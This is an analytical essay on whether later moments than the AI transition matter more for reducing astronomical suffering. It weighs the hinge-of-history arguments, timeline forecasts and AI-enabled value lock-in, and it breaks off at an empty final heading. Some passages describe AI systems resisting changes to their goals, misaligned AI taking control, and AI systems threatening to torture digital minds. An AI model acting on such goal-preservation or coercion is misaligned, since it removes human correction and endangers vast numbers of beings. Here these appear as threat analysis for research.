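# Could moments after the AI transition matter more for preventing astronomical suffering?

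## What makes one moment matter more than another for suffering risks?

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts. The definition goes back to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), which argues that people discussing the far future tend to picture either extinction or utopia. This leaves out the possibility that humans, or AI systems with unintended goals, spread through space and produce suffering on an enormous scale.

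Writers differ on how bad an outcome must be to count as an s-risk. *‘S-risks’*, a profile of the field by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says the future will very likely contain some suffering, and potentially far more than Earth has seen so far. But people who use the term often mean a future so bad that extinction would be preferable. 80,000 Hours guesses that such a future is very unlikely, much less likely than extinction, but adds that the subject is too neglected for anyone to be sure. It estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing s-risks.

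The scale of suffering risks comes mostly from the number of beings who might exist. DiGiovanni explains in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that a civilisation that settles space could contain vastly more sentient beings than Earth does now, whether biological organisms or digital minds, which run on computers. Philosophers dispute whether digital minds could suffer, but if they can, their suffering would make up a large part of any total.

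Researchers commonly sort s-risks into three kinds, using a typology from the Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group. Incidental s-risks are side effects of pursuing some other goal. For example, an interstellar civilisation might need huge computations and run them on minds that suffer. Agential s-risks come from deliberate harm, as when a vengeful ruler gains control of very powerful technology. Natural s-risks involve no agent's intervention, and the standard example is wild animals suffering on planets across the universe. The difference between kinds can be small. If settlers carry wildlife to new planets without thinking about the animals, DiGiovanni classes the result as incidental, although the animals would suffer in the same way as on a planet where life arose on its own.

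Nothing on this scale has happened yet. The nearest precedent is factory farming, which is of the incidental kind because the suffering is a side effect of producing cheap meat. Meat producers have killed at least 10 billion land animals every year since 1970, and by 2020 they were killing about 70 billion a year. DiGiovanni suggests that the rise of factory farming plausibly caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history, and traces that rise to the Industrial Revolution, which also made economies grow much faster. New technology and growing wealth made the harm possible.

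### Why the AI transition looks like the time to act

Most of the suffering at issue would occur far in the future, if at all, so it is unclear whether anyone can do anything about it now. The effects of an action today might fade out, or turn harmful for reasons nobody could have foreseen. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. DiGiovanni offers two ways around it. One is to look for persistent states, which are conditions that last a very long time once the world enters them. If two such states are within reach and one is much more prone to s-risks, a person needs to predict only the fairly near-term effects that push the world towards one or the other, not what happens over the following million years. The other way is to put future people in a better position to prevent s-risks themselves, since they will know more about the dangers.

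The AI transition is the period in which AI systems match and then far exceed humans and take over most research, production and decisions. Many researchers treat it as the best time to act because it could start a persistent state. Developers can copy an AI system far more easily than anyone can train more people. A system with goals also has a reason to protect them from change, because it judges any proposed change by its current goals. An AI that defeated its rivals and fixed its goals might determine how most of the resources within reach are used, for good or ill. People alive today may also be able to shape the conditions under which the first such systems appear.

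That is a strong case for the first of DiGiovanni's strategies. The second leaves more room for doubt. If future people will know more and can still make some of the large decisions, the best thing to do now might be to prepare for those decisions. To weigh the two strategies, we need some idea of what it means for one moment to matter more than another.

### Pivotal moments and influential people

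The moral philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", but never argued for the claim at length. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, tried to make it precise enough to assess. In his version, people alive now are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. MacAskill thinks this is quite unlikely, but his definition of "influential" is useful whether or not he is right.

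MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time as the expected good that someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it. This is narrower than importance. Suppose a hunter-gatherer had an opportunity to shape the entire future of the human race but no way of knowing it. MacAskill describes this as an unusually pivotal time, because so much depended on what happened. It was still not an influential time, because people cannot use resources to exploit an opportunity they cannot find out about. Factory farming may be a similar case. An engineer around 1800 could perhaps have nudged industrial society onto a different path, but could hardly have known that billions of chickens were at stake.

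A person can also be highly influential without changing anything. MacAskill imagines someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would go on to do, had the chance to talk him out of entering politics, and chose not to. That person counts as highly influential because the measure concerns what people can do, whether or not they do it. Influence also varies between people living at the same time. A farmer in the Central African Republic may lack the opportunities that a well-connected donor has, which is why MacAskill prefers to speak of "person-times".

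Later people can be more influential than earlier ones, even if their opportunities are worse, because they may know more. MacAskill illustrates this with a calculation. A donor today has a 60% chance of choosing the right use for some money, which does 1 unit of good if the choice is right and nothing if it is wrong. Somebody in the future, with better evidence, has an 80% chance. The expected good is 0.6 units if the donor spends the money and 0.8 if the successor does, so the donor should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units to pass the money on.

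The same reasoning applies to opportunities that might never arise, as is usual with events in the far future. Say the donor's best option today is worth 1 unit. If a successor has even odds of finding an option worth 2 units or one worth 0.5, handing over the money has an expected value of 1.25, so the donor should do it. If the chance of the better option is only 10%, the expected value falls to 0.65, and the donor should spend the money now. So even if a later moment would matter far more than the present, saving for it can be a mistake when it is unlikely to come.

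MacAskill fits influentialness into a model by Philip Trammell, who works on when philanthropists should give. Three factors determine the expected good done at a given time: the amount of resources spent, how quickly returns diminish as spending rises, and a scale factor that reflects the opportunities available at that time. Trammell models the diminishing returns with what economists call an isoelastic function. In its standard form, this gives

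expected good at time t = h × x^(1−η) / (1−η)

where x is the amount spent, η (a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1 in the simplest case) sets how fast returns diminish, and h is the scale factor for time t. If η is 0, the last pound does as much good as the first. If η is 0.5, four times the money does only twice the good, so a time with double the scale factor is worth as much to a donor as a quadrupled budget. Influentialness is h and nothing else. A donor might do more good in the future because h is higher then, or merely because there is more money to spend, and an argument for one of these is not an argument for the other.

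### What someone earlier can do

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, a reply to MacAskill, Mogensen (2022) examines some unclear points in the definition, including whose beliefs determine the "expected" good. MacAskill says that the probabilities are our own. But given our beliefs, the hunter-gatherer could have done an enormous amount of expected good without realising it, which would make them influential after all. Mogensen suggests asking what the person would have chosen if they had been trying to do the most good, using their own beliefs to determine the choice and ours to judge its value. An ignorant hunter-gatherer would almost certainly have chosen something other than the action we think would have done so much good, so they still don't count as influential.

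The distinction between spending and investing is harder to fix. MacAskill counts time devoted to increasing the number of impartial altruists as investment. Yet he also says that a European in 1600 might have had a real opportunity to benefit the long-run future directly by shaping the values of the time, for instance through religious institutions. Mogensen asks why one of these should be investment and the other not. A natural definition of investment, any use of resources that aims at a distant benefit, would cover practically everything people do for the sake of the far future, leaving no choice between spending and investing.

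This ambiguity matters a lot for s-risks. DiGiovanni recommends, among other interventions, research into AI designs that are less prone to destructive conflict. Suppose someone does this research now and it makes a difference only centuries later, when two powerful AI systems confront each other. It is unclear whether the researcher has spent resources during the AI transition or invested them in the later confrontation. It is more useful to ask how much the researcher changed the outcome of the confrontation, which we can't determine from how pivotal that moment was or how much influence those present had.

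How much people can affect a moment from earlier on is a separate consideration. MacAskill notes in a footnote that even if a single event fixes the values that govern the rest of history, earlier times could still be very influential if they gave people a chance to shape the values of those alive when it happens. Toby Ord makes the more general point in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that if a society could settle into any of several lasting states, early actions may change which one it ends up in. But this influence has limits. MacAskill writes that people in a million years' time may have extraordinary opportunities, but that this is irrelevant to anyone who is certain that no resources can reach them.

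The three quantities don't always go together. Suppose that in the year 2500 an assembly votes on whether to send self-copying probes to other stars, and that nobody can call the probes back. The vote is pivotal if a great deal depends on the result. The members are influential if they understand what is at stake and can use their resources to sway the vote. People today can affect the vote only if something they leave behind, such as a law, a body of research or a fund, still influences the assembly. The vote could be pivotal even if the members had no idea of the consequences, and nothing we leave behind might influence them even if they were wise and powerful.

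### A test for later moments

Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025), in *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?*, give a reason not to try to work out whether the true hinge of history falls during the AI transition or after it. They took six definitions of the hinge from philosophers, futurists and activists, added their own based on decision theory, and judged all seven by whether they centre on human agency, are relevant to decisions, and have implications for the use of resources. None fully met all three criteria. Roussos and colleagues still think that present existential risks call for urgent attention, but they argue that strong action does not need the premise that the present is the most critical time in history, and that looking at particular risks and decisions is more productive.

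This removes a burden from both sides. Someone who wants to work on s-risks during the AI transition does not have to prove that nothing later will ever matter as much. Someone who doubts that priority does not have to identify the one moment that matters most, only a later moment that deserves some of the attention and money now going to AI. None of the authors above supplies a test for such a moment. The one used here has three conditions:

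1. Its outcome is still open.
2. Much suffering hangs on it.
3. Someone today can affect it.

The first condition rules out decisions that the AI transition has already effectively settled. If the systems that emerge from it have fixed goals and face no serious opposition, a later debate about what to do with the galaxy may not change the outcome. The second condition requires the possible outcomes to differ in how much suffering they involve. A period could contain terrible suffering and still fail this condition if every available choice led to about the same amount. The third condition connects a distant event to decisions about money or careers now. It requires that people today can predict their effect on the later moment well enough to tell whether they are making things better or worse.

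All three are matters of degree, and they combine more like multiplication than addition. Nobody has a reason to prepare for a moment they have practically no chance of affecting, even if the suffering of a trillion beings depends on it.

Three candidates seem worth testing this way. The first is deciding who may settle space, what they may build there, and whether they take animals or digital minds with them. The second is meeting an alien civilisation, which might lead to trade or war. The third is bargaining or conflict among mature AI systems, which are systems after the transition that operate near the limits of technology and control large resources. One side might threaten to cause suffering unless it gets its way.

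## Do the doubts about a hinge of history apply with more force to suffering risks?

The case for putting nearly all effort into the AI transition depends on our time being exceptional. MacAskill gives two general reasons to doubt that it is, one based on the number of people who are likely to live after us and the other on how influence has changed over history. Philosophers have mostly debated these reasons with human extinction in mind, and several of the best replies rely on features of extinction that s-risks don't share.

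### The argument from base rates

MacAskill uses the self-sampling assumption to estimate how likely it is, before considering any evidence about AI, that people alive today are among the most influential ever. Under this principle, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, people should reason as if they were a random sample from everyone who ever lives. This is unremarkable in everyday cases. For example, Scotland has 5.4 million inhabitants, so someone who knows only that they live there has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among its 100 funniest people.

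The chance is tiny for the hinge of history claim because the future could hold so many people. Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years, and if just a billion people lived in each century, ten thousand trillion people would still be to come. If people settled 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way with populations like Earth's, there would be a trillion trillion. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance that a given person is among the million most influential is one in 100 million, roughly the chance of winning a lottery.

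A low starting probability, or prior, doesn't refute a claim. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10^68, and we still believe it when we see it. What matters is how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, a ratio that statisticians call the Bayes factor:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05 gives a factor of around 3, and statisticians regard a factor of 100 as decisive. The case for treating the AI transition as the hinge consists of informal arguments about events that haven't happened yet. MacAskill sees no reason to give these arguments 3 million times the weight of a well-run trial.

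A simpler explanation for why the present looks decisive is that people are bad at judging such things, partly because current events are more vivid than future inventions. More than 2,000 years ago, the philosopher Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rival Chinese states because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". MacAskill (2019) roughly quantified the problem in an earlier version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* If just one of the past hundred centuries would have looked as decisive to its inhabitants as ours does to us, then looking decisive gives a Bayes factor of at most 100, which raises a prior of one in 100,000 for this century to only about one in 1,000. MacAskill's own estimate at the time was between 0.1% and 1%, though he said the figures felt very made-up.

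### Disputes about the prior

Critics have concentrated on the prior because the conclusion depends mostly on it. Mogensen objects that MacAskill makes a long future part of the hinge of history claim, whereas Parfit thought of the hinge as a time when human survival is in doubt. If the number of people still to come, N, is uncertain, the prior should be the average of 1/N across the possible futures, not 1 divided by the average of N.

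Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. If it is, a person alive today has a 1 in 7,700 chance of being among the million most influential people from now on. Multiplying this by 10% gives an overall chance of at least 1 in 77,000, whatever happens in the other 90% of cases. That is 13 orders of magnitude higher than the figure MacAskill derives from a trillion trillion future people.

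Mogensen's correction helps someone who works on extinction much more than someone who works on s-risks, because all the added probability comes from futures in which everyone dies soon. If nothing replaces us, those futures contain no astronomical suffering caused by humans. Where such suffering is possible, the population is usually enormous, and the prior falls back to one in 100 million or less. An important exception is that AI systems might displace humanity and fill space with minds that suffer but never get to decide anything. Few beings could then have influenced the outcome, even though a huge number would suffer. It is unclear whether minds like these belong in the count.

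Toby Ord, commenting on the 2019 post, rejected the uniform prior altogether. Some decisive events can happen only once. If humanity goes extinct, or a group fixes its values for good, no later century can be the one in which that happens, so earlier centuries deserve more of the probability. Ord illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of something that has never happened before. After n periods without it, the chance that it happens in the next period is

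1 / (n + 2)

Homo sapiens has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a decisive event this century comes to roughly 1 in 2,000. Ord then counted lives instead of years. He estimated that about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the chance to 5%, or to 2.5% under a slightly different rule that he prefers.

MacAskill replied that the rule gives absurd answers to similar questions. The first human would have had to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even knowing that billions would follow. If history contained exactly three people, their chances of being the most influential would add up to only 75%, although one of them has to be. He also noted that Ord was estimating the chance that extinction or lock-in happens this century, which is different from the chance that people today are best placed to do something about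 it.

Ord answered that he wouldn't use the rule for strength when the total population is fixed, and that the uniform prior has implausible implications. Extinction or lock-in in the next hundred years would make our time a strong candidate for the most influential ever. Someone who thinks there is practically no chance of living at such a time must also think that extinction and lock-in are practically impossible in that period. This seems a good objection to using the uniform prior with great confidence, even if Laplace's rule isn't the right replacement.

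Other critics think MacAskill misidentifies what is surprising. If a hundred trillion people are to come, it is already very unlikely that we would be among roughly the first hundred billion, yet we know that we are. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the million most influential people all belong to this early group. Someone who knows they are early should then put their own chance of being one of the million at one in a million, a hundred times MacAskill's figure. This result stays the same however large the future is. On this view, we should ask whether early people have unusual influence, which we can investigate, rather than whether being one of them would be a strange coincidence.

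There is a more general reason not to rely on a figure like one in 100 million. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, draws on Ord and colleagues' point that when an argument gives a tiny probability to a high-stakes event, the chance that the argument is flawed may be far greater than that probability. Suppose someone is 99% confident in a prior of one in 100,000 for this century and gives the remaining 1% to Ord's figure of 5%. Their combined prior is about 1 in 2,000, and the Bayes factor of 100 that MacAskill allowed would raise it to about 5%. So a small doubt about the method is enough to turn a negligible probability into one worth acting on.

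### Whether influence keeps rising

MacAskill's other argument, which doesn't depend on priors, is that people have become more influential over time, mainly because they know more. Knowledge should keep growing, so the people who inherit our resources will probably be more influential than we are.

The main example is a well-educated European in 1600, who would have believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw gave rise to mice. They had never heard of most threats to humanity's survival and could have done nothing about them. Their moral views were also badly wrong by our standards, since they took slavery and the torture of heretics for granted. To benefit the distant future, they would have done better to pass their money on to us. MacAskill thinks the same is true, though less clearly, of people in 1920 and 1970. Scientists developed the idea of a nuclear winter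 only in the 1980s, and the philosophy of how to value future populations became a serious field only after 1984.

Work on s-risks fits this pattern well, because the subject is young and there is plenty left to find out. If anyone is researching s-risks in 2100, they should know a great deal that nobody knows now.

Mogensen objects that MacAskill says a lot about why we are more influential than earlier people, but little about whether those people were more influential than their own predecessors. Much of the supposed trend is therefore a single comparison between the present and the past. It implies that the present is unusual, which the base-rate argument gives us reason to doubt. Mogensen also objects that the comparison covers the good people can do by spending but leaves out the good they can do by investing. If both had risen equally fast, the historical record would show spending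 becoming steadily more valuable but would still give no reason to save.

Our successors' better knowledge also helps us only if they want what we want. MacAskill grants that it is contentious whether values are improving. A Victorian who wanted Victorian values to prevail would have had little reason to hand money to people with quite different aims. Someone who gives special weight to preventing suffering is in a similar position unless they expect later generations to share that priority.

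The AI transition could also break the trend. MacAskill extrapolates from a period when humans made all the important decisions. If AI systems take over most decisions, humans might know far more than they do today and still have less influence.

One reply to both of MacAskill's arguments is that we may only need to be among the most influential people of the next thousand years, because only times that our resources can reach matter to the decision. MacAskill accepts that this weaker claim is much more plausible. If a hundred billion people live in that period, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100,000, and raising this to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about 11,000 instead of 10 million.

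He objects that the evidence for our being special doesn't single out the present decade, or even this century. Economic growth is one strong piece of that evidence. If the world economy grew by just 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth like ours can't last, so we live in an unusual period, and people are most likely to invent decisive technologies when growth is fast. But the same reasoning would apply to someone born in 2200. To favour our own lifetimes over the next few centuries, we need evidence that something decisive is about to happen.

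### Acting as if the hinge were now

Even a small chance of living at the hinge might be enough to act on. MacAskill himself found it plausible that people should put significant resources into whatever would be best if we live at the hinge, whether the probability of that is 30% or 0.1%. Some writers go further and say that we should act as if we do, because wrongly waiting is much worse than wrongly acting now. If we save our resources and the hinge is now, we lose the opportunity for good, but if we act now and the hinge is a thousand years away, our successors still have plenty of time to save for it.

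This argument works well for extinction, which would leave nobody to use what we saved. For s-risks, the two mistakes are closer in size, because people who survive the AI transition could still use those savings, and failing to prepare for a later moment might be just as irreversible as failing to prepare for this one.

The conclusion also depends on whether money saved now would be available and well used at the later moment. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the hinge for s-risks is now. Acting now does 100 units of good if it is and 1 unit if it isn't, so the expected good is 10.9 units. Saving does 100 units of good if the hinge is later and the money is available and well used then, and none otherwise. Saving is then the better choice if the chance of that success, given a later hinge, is above about 12%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that unequal stakes alone can't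 determine whether to act now or save.

### Surviving does not end the danger

MacAskill describes two views on which ours could be the most important time in history. On the time of perils view, humanity is passing through a period of unusually high extinction risk and will be much safer once it has gained wisdom or spread to other planets. On the value lock-in view, some group or AI system will soon be able to fix its values indefinitely. People who work on extinction can appeal to either view, but those who work on s-risks can appeal mainly to lock-in.

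Part of the reason is arithmetical. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, the chance of lasting n centuries is (1 − r)^n. At 1% per century, the chance of lasting 1,000 centuries is about 1 in 23,000. Anyone who expects humanity to have a long future therefore has to expect the risk to fall at some point, and the time before it falls will be more dangerous than the time after.

No similar argument applies to suffering, because a civilisation can survive an episode of it. Suppose an interstellar civilisation has a 1% chance per century of an episode of astronomical suffering, such as a war in which one side carries out threats to torture digital minds. The civilisation could last 1,000 centuries without that risk ever falling, and it would expect ten such episodes in that time.

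Preventing extinction can even make s-risks worse. A civilisation that dies out in 2050 creates no suffering in other galaxies, unless it leaves behind AI systems that do. Parfit thought our time was so critical because humanity lives on one planet, and that later times would be less critical once people had spread out. That is reasonable for risks like an asteroid killing everyone, but every settled planet is also another place where suffering could occur.

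The same difference weakens Ord's reason for giving more probability to early times. Extinction can happen only once and prevents everything after it, whereas an episode of suffering usually doesn't prevent later ones. Ord's reasoning still applies to an s-risk that begins with lock-in, because whoever permanently locks in their values prevents anyone else from doing so.

Some of the case for early influence carries over. MacAskill gives several reasons why a civilisation on one planet might offer unusual opportunities, and only one of them, its vulnerability to a single disaster, is specific to extinction. The present world economy is also tiny compared with that of a civilisation spread over many stars, so a given amount of money is a much larger share of the whole. We can still talk to nearly everyone without long delays, whereas a message takes four years to reach the nearest star and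 a hundred thousand to cross the galaxy. A law against cruelty to digital minds would be far easier to agree on and enforce before anyone leaves the solar system.

So the doubts about a hinge of history apply with more force to s-risks. Without the time of perils view, the case for acting during the AI transition depends much more on whether the transition locks anything in.

### Is it too early to work on suffering risks?

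S-risks tend to come later than extinction risks, so the best time to work on them may also be later. Baumann (2020) makes this argument in *Thoughts on patient philanthropy*, from the perspective of someone whose main aim is to reduce suffering. He assumes that people can usually do more about a risk in the years, or perhaps decades, before it arises than long beforehand. Serious s-risks require very advanced technology, which he considered arguably far off. It would then make sense to build up money, knowledge and a community of researchers for now, and to work on s-risks directly once it is clearer how they might occur.

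How influential a time is therefore depends partly on what a person cares about. Somebody who expects an engineered pandemic within 20 years should spend money soon on preventing it, while somebody who fears what an interstellar civilisation might do has, on this view, much longer to prepare.

The rule about timing is plausible but has exceptions. Baumann notes that early work can be unusually effective if it helps to create a research field. Very few people fund work on s-risks, so the best opportunities may still be available now but taken by the time later donors look for them. He also acknowledges that a harmful political or social development could become fixed within decades and cause an s-risk much later. In that case people would need to act before it became fixed. In 2020 he didn't think anyone could identify such a pathway clearly enough to rely on it, though he named the influence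 of malevolent people and the limits of moral concern as candidates.

Baumann's most important exception is AI. He wrote that if advanced AI were to bring radical change soon, there would be a unique opportunity to reduce s-risks now, and investing for later would arguably make little sense. MacAskill wrote in 2020 that growth might slow and that humanity might stay mostly on Earth for thousands of years, though his later work puts more emphasis on the AI transition.

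Expectations have changed a great deal since then. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). They all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean roughly AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guesses that AI itself causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

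The group's forecasts have moved quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines had shortened only slightly. The sharp change came less than three months later.

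The group's forecasts have also been too early before. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, included measurable predictions for that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that real progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. An error of that size would delay the AI transition by a year or two. The forecasts would have to be wrong by decades for the premise that the transition is far off to hold.

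An AI that can do research still falls short of the technology that the worst s-risks require. It can speed up the design of a space probe, but somebody still has to build the factories and launch the probe, which cannot reach the nearest star in under four years. Baumann's rule therefore has different implications for different risks. If powerful AI systems could threaten each other within a decade, we are already in the years just before that risk, and the rule favours working now to prevent such threats. If the risk is a meeting with an alien civilisation millions of years from now, the rule still favours leaving the work until later, provided that nothing we do sooner determines how the meeting goes.

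The forecasts also provide some of the evidence that the restricted claim lacked. MacAskill could reasonably say in 2020 that fast growth made the next few centuries special without making our lifetimes special. A transition likely to begin within a few years is evidence about our lifetimes in particular. This evidence doesn't show that the transition will determine how much suffering there is, but it makes the present harder to treat as an ordinary part of a long period of growth.

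### The odds against any particular later moment

None of this makes a strong case for any particular later moment, because the base-rate argument counts against them too. Under the self-sampling assumption, every group of a million people has the same prior of being the most influential million. If the prior for us is one in 100 million, it is the same for the million people who have the most say when the first probes leave the solar system, and for the million who deal with the first alien signal. Later people together have most of the probability only because there are so many of them.

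This is enough for MacAskill's purposes, because someone who saves money and lets their successors decide when to spend it doesn't need to know when the best moment will come. But someone who devotes a career to rules for settling space is betting on one particular moment. They need evidence for that moment just as a person working on AI needs evidence for this one, and their evidence also consists of informal arguments about things that haven't happened. We could raise the prior by defining the moment broadly. "The settlement of the galaxy" might include a large share of everyone who ever lives, but it would last at least a hundred thousand years, which is too long to prepare for as a single moment.

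MacAskill lists some future times that might be especially influential, including the founding of a world government and the beginning of settlement in other solar systems and, later, other galaxies. Interstellar settlement might bring benefits only after a very long time, so most people would place little value on it, and those who cared about the distant future could gain a great deal of influence with few resources. But he thinks that if the most influential times are still to come, they will probably be influential for reasons nobody has thought of yet. That favours general preparation, such as research and better institutions, over detailed plans for one event.

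The prior is equally low for the AI transition and for any particular later moment, so it gives no reason to favor either. Evidence about cause and effect could favor one over the other, most importantly evidence about whether the AI transition will leave later decisions open.

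## Could the AI transition settle the later moments in advance?

A vote on space settlement in 2500 would decide very little if AI systems with fixed goals already controlled every launch site. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the most detailed argument that something like this is possible. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

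They define a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards. Extinction counts, and so would waves of settlers leaving Earth in many directions, if that made worldwide coordination impossible for good. Change doesn't have to be impossible, so the definition covers a cruel law that a ruler could repeal at any time but never will. The world doesn't have to stand still either. This makes lock-in a little broader than DiGiovanni's idea of a persistent state.

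### How an order could preserve itself

The argument starts from AI systems' incentive to protect their goals. For example, an AI that exists to keep a particular constitution in force will resist any attempt to make it defend a better one. DiGiovanni notes that an AI can start a persistent state only if it can also stop humans from interfering with its goals.

Humans also have reasons to protect their values, but they have usually failed to do so. Rulers die, their successors disagree with them, and written instructions don't cover new situations. Finnveden and colleagues point out that we can't ask the people who wrote the Bible about dilemmas that new technology has raised. Digital minds would remove this limit, because an institution could store a mind that understands its purpose in detail and run it whenever a hard case needed a ruling. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*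 (2025), MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of interpreting what they wrote.

Computer memory develops faults too, but keeping several copies corrects most of them. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has an independent 1% chance of going wrong before the next check. If the institution keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the chance of a wrong result is about 1 in 3,400. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000, and the risk falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. A meteorite could destroy every copy in one place, so the institution would also need to keep them far apart.

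Perfect storage doesn't stop an AI's goals from shifting as it learns. Human values seem to be spread across many intuitions and habits of thought, and if AI systems are similar, new experiences could change what they want. Finnveden and colleagues suggest checking for this with fresh copies of the original system. Before an important decision, the institution would start several copies, describe the situation to each differently, and compare their answers. If its experienced systems reached conclusions that the fresh copies firmly rejected, that would be a sign of drift. Supervisors could also frequently reset the AI systems that do ordinary work, test them in simulated crises, and inspect their internal computations. A very cautious institution could stop its systems from doing philosophy at all. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate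 unwanted drift in practice, but they are less sure of this step than of the others.

All of this requires AI systems that pursue the intended goal, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem, because human-level systems would be enough, and an institution without rivals could use slow and expensive safety methods. If developers fail to solve even that version, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge rather than ordinary politics to continue.

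The remaining step is to keep rivals out. Finnveden and colleagues consider a "dominant institution", which has uncontested military and economic power and can produce any number of loyal AI systems. It would not depend on human workers or soldiers, so no strike or mutiny could bring it down. It would mainly have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a comparable power, or escaping to unsettled parts of space. It could even afford to assign one AI to watch each person. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, and Finnveden and colleagues expected the price to fall. Asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten human civilisation mainly by blocking out sunlight, and machines running on nuclear power could survive without it.

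Permanent control could come in stages. MacAskill describes a world government that is secure for 10 years, uses that time to make itself secure for another 20, and then does the same for another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control. He thinks the American Founding Fathers might turn out to have locked in some of their values, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds liberal principles into institutions that AI enforces.

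Leaders might also begin this process without wanting to rule forever. Finnveden and colleagues note that AGI could greatly speed up wars and shifts of power. A leader who only wanted to live safely to old age might then need to make the world far more stable than it would otherwise be, and once they had done that, making it even more stable could take little extra effort.

### What could still upset a locked-in order

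No regime has come close to lasting forever, which seems to count against all this. Nazi Germany, which Hitler said would last a thousand years, lasted 12. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the usual causes of collapse could disappear. A world government would have no foreign enemies, digital rulers wouldn't age, loyal machines wouldn't rebel, and a society that had already invented everything would face no disruptive inventions.

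People disagree about how much each cause mattered in the past. The economist Bryan Caplan argued that the succession of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future, suggests that if dictators did not age, they would stay in power only four years longer on average. If Sandberg is right, immortality alone would add little stability, and most of it would have to come from the loyalty of AI systems.

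Finnveden and colleagues say even a well-designed order could end if it met an alien civilisation as strong as itself, if it ran out of usable energy, or if some physical event disrupted the whole universe. They consider aliens the most likely of these threats, but think the first meeting is probably billions of years away. They are unsure whether centralised power would be unusually vulnerable to hacking. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

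These claims are about what is feasible, not what will happen. Perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution that they couldn't later change. Perhaps people who reflect for long enough come to agree about what is good, in which case the starting point would matter much less. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, called lock-in a weak point in his case and his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" (*Weak point in "most important century"*, 2021). *AGI and Lock-in* fills much of that gap by making a credible case that lock-in is technically feasible, but it doesn't show that anyone will do it.

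### A cure for suffering or a cause of it

A settled future could be good or terrible for those who want to prevent s-risks. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) consider a superintelligent AI that becomes a singleton, the world's single highest-level decision-making agency. Such an AI could prevent almost any outcome that conflicted with its goals.

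This would help most with suffering that nobody intends but that competition makes hard to avoid. Suppose most future workers are digital copies of human minds, and anxious workers are more productive than happy ones. Employers who refused to use anxious workers would lose out to employers who used them, even if everyone disliked the result. A compassionate singleton could stop this. It could also prevent people from using advanced technology for cruelty, such as filling game worlds with conscious characters for players to hurt.

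But a singleton could itself cause suffering on the same scale. Evolution seems to have produced pain because it is useful for guiding behaviour, and a superintelligence might build worker robots that feel pain for the same reason. One that cared only about humans, or had no concern for suffering at all, would have no reason to look for a kinder design. Bostrom has estimated that 10^14 potential lives are lost with each second of delay in settling space. If an AI took that figure literally, then even if it wanted as much happiness as possible, it might send out robots that suffer rather than take the time to design better ones.

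A singleton would settle the later moments in advance, either because it is compassionate and has already solved the problem or because it is indifferent and no one can stop the suffering any more. In Sotala and Gloor's worst category of outcome, lives filled mostly with suffering outnumber happy ones among everyone who will ever live. Such an outcome is much easier to imagine with lock-in, because without it later generations could still make things better.

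The suffering need not begin straight away. DiGiovanni is concerned with states that are *prone* to s-risks, and these might look harmless when the world enters them. A permanent law that treats digital minds as property would cause no suffering in a society without conscious software, but could cause a great deal once conscious software became useful. DiGiovanni warns that it may be hard to tell which states are dangerous. A gradual slide into one would involve no single event that people could try to stop, and DiGiovanni warns that this may be hard to prevent too.

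### Why much could stay open

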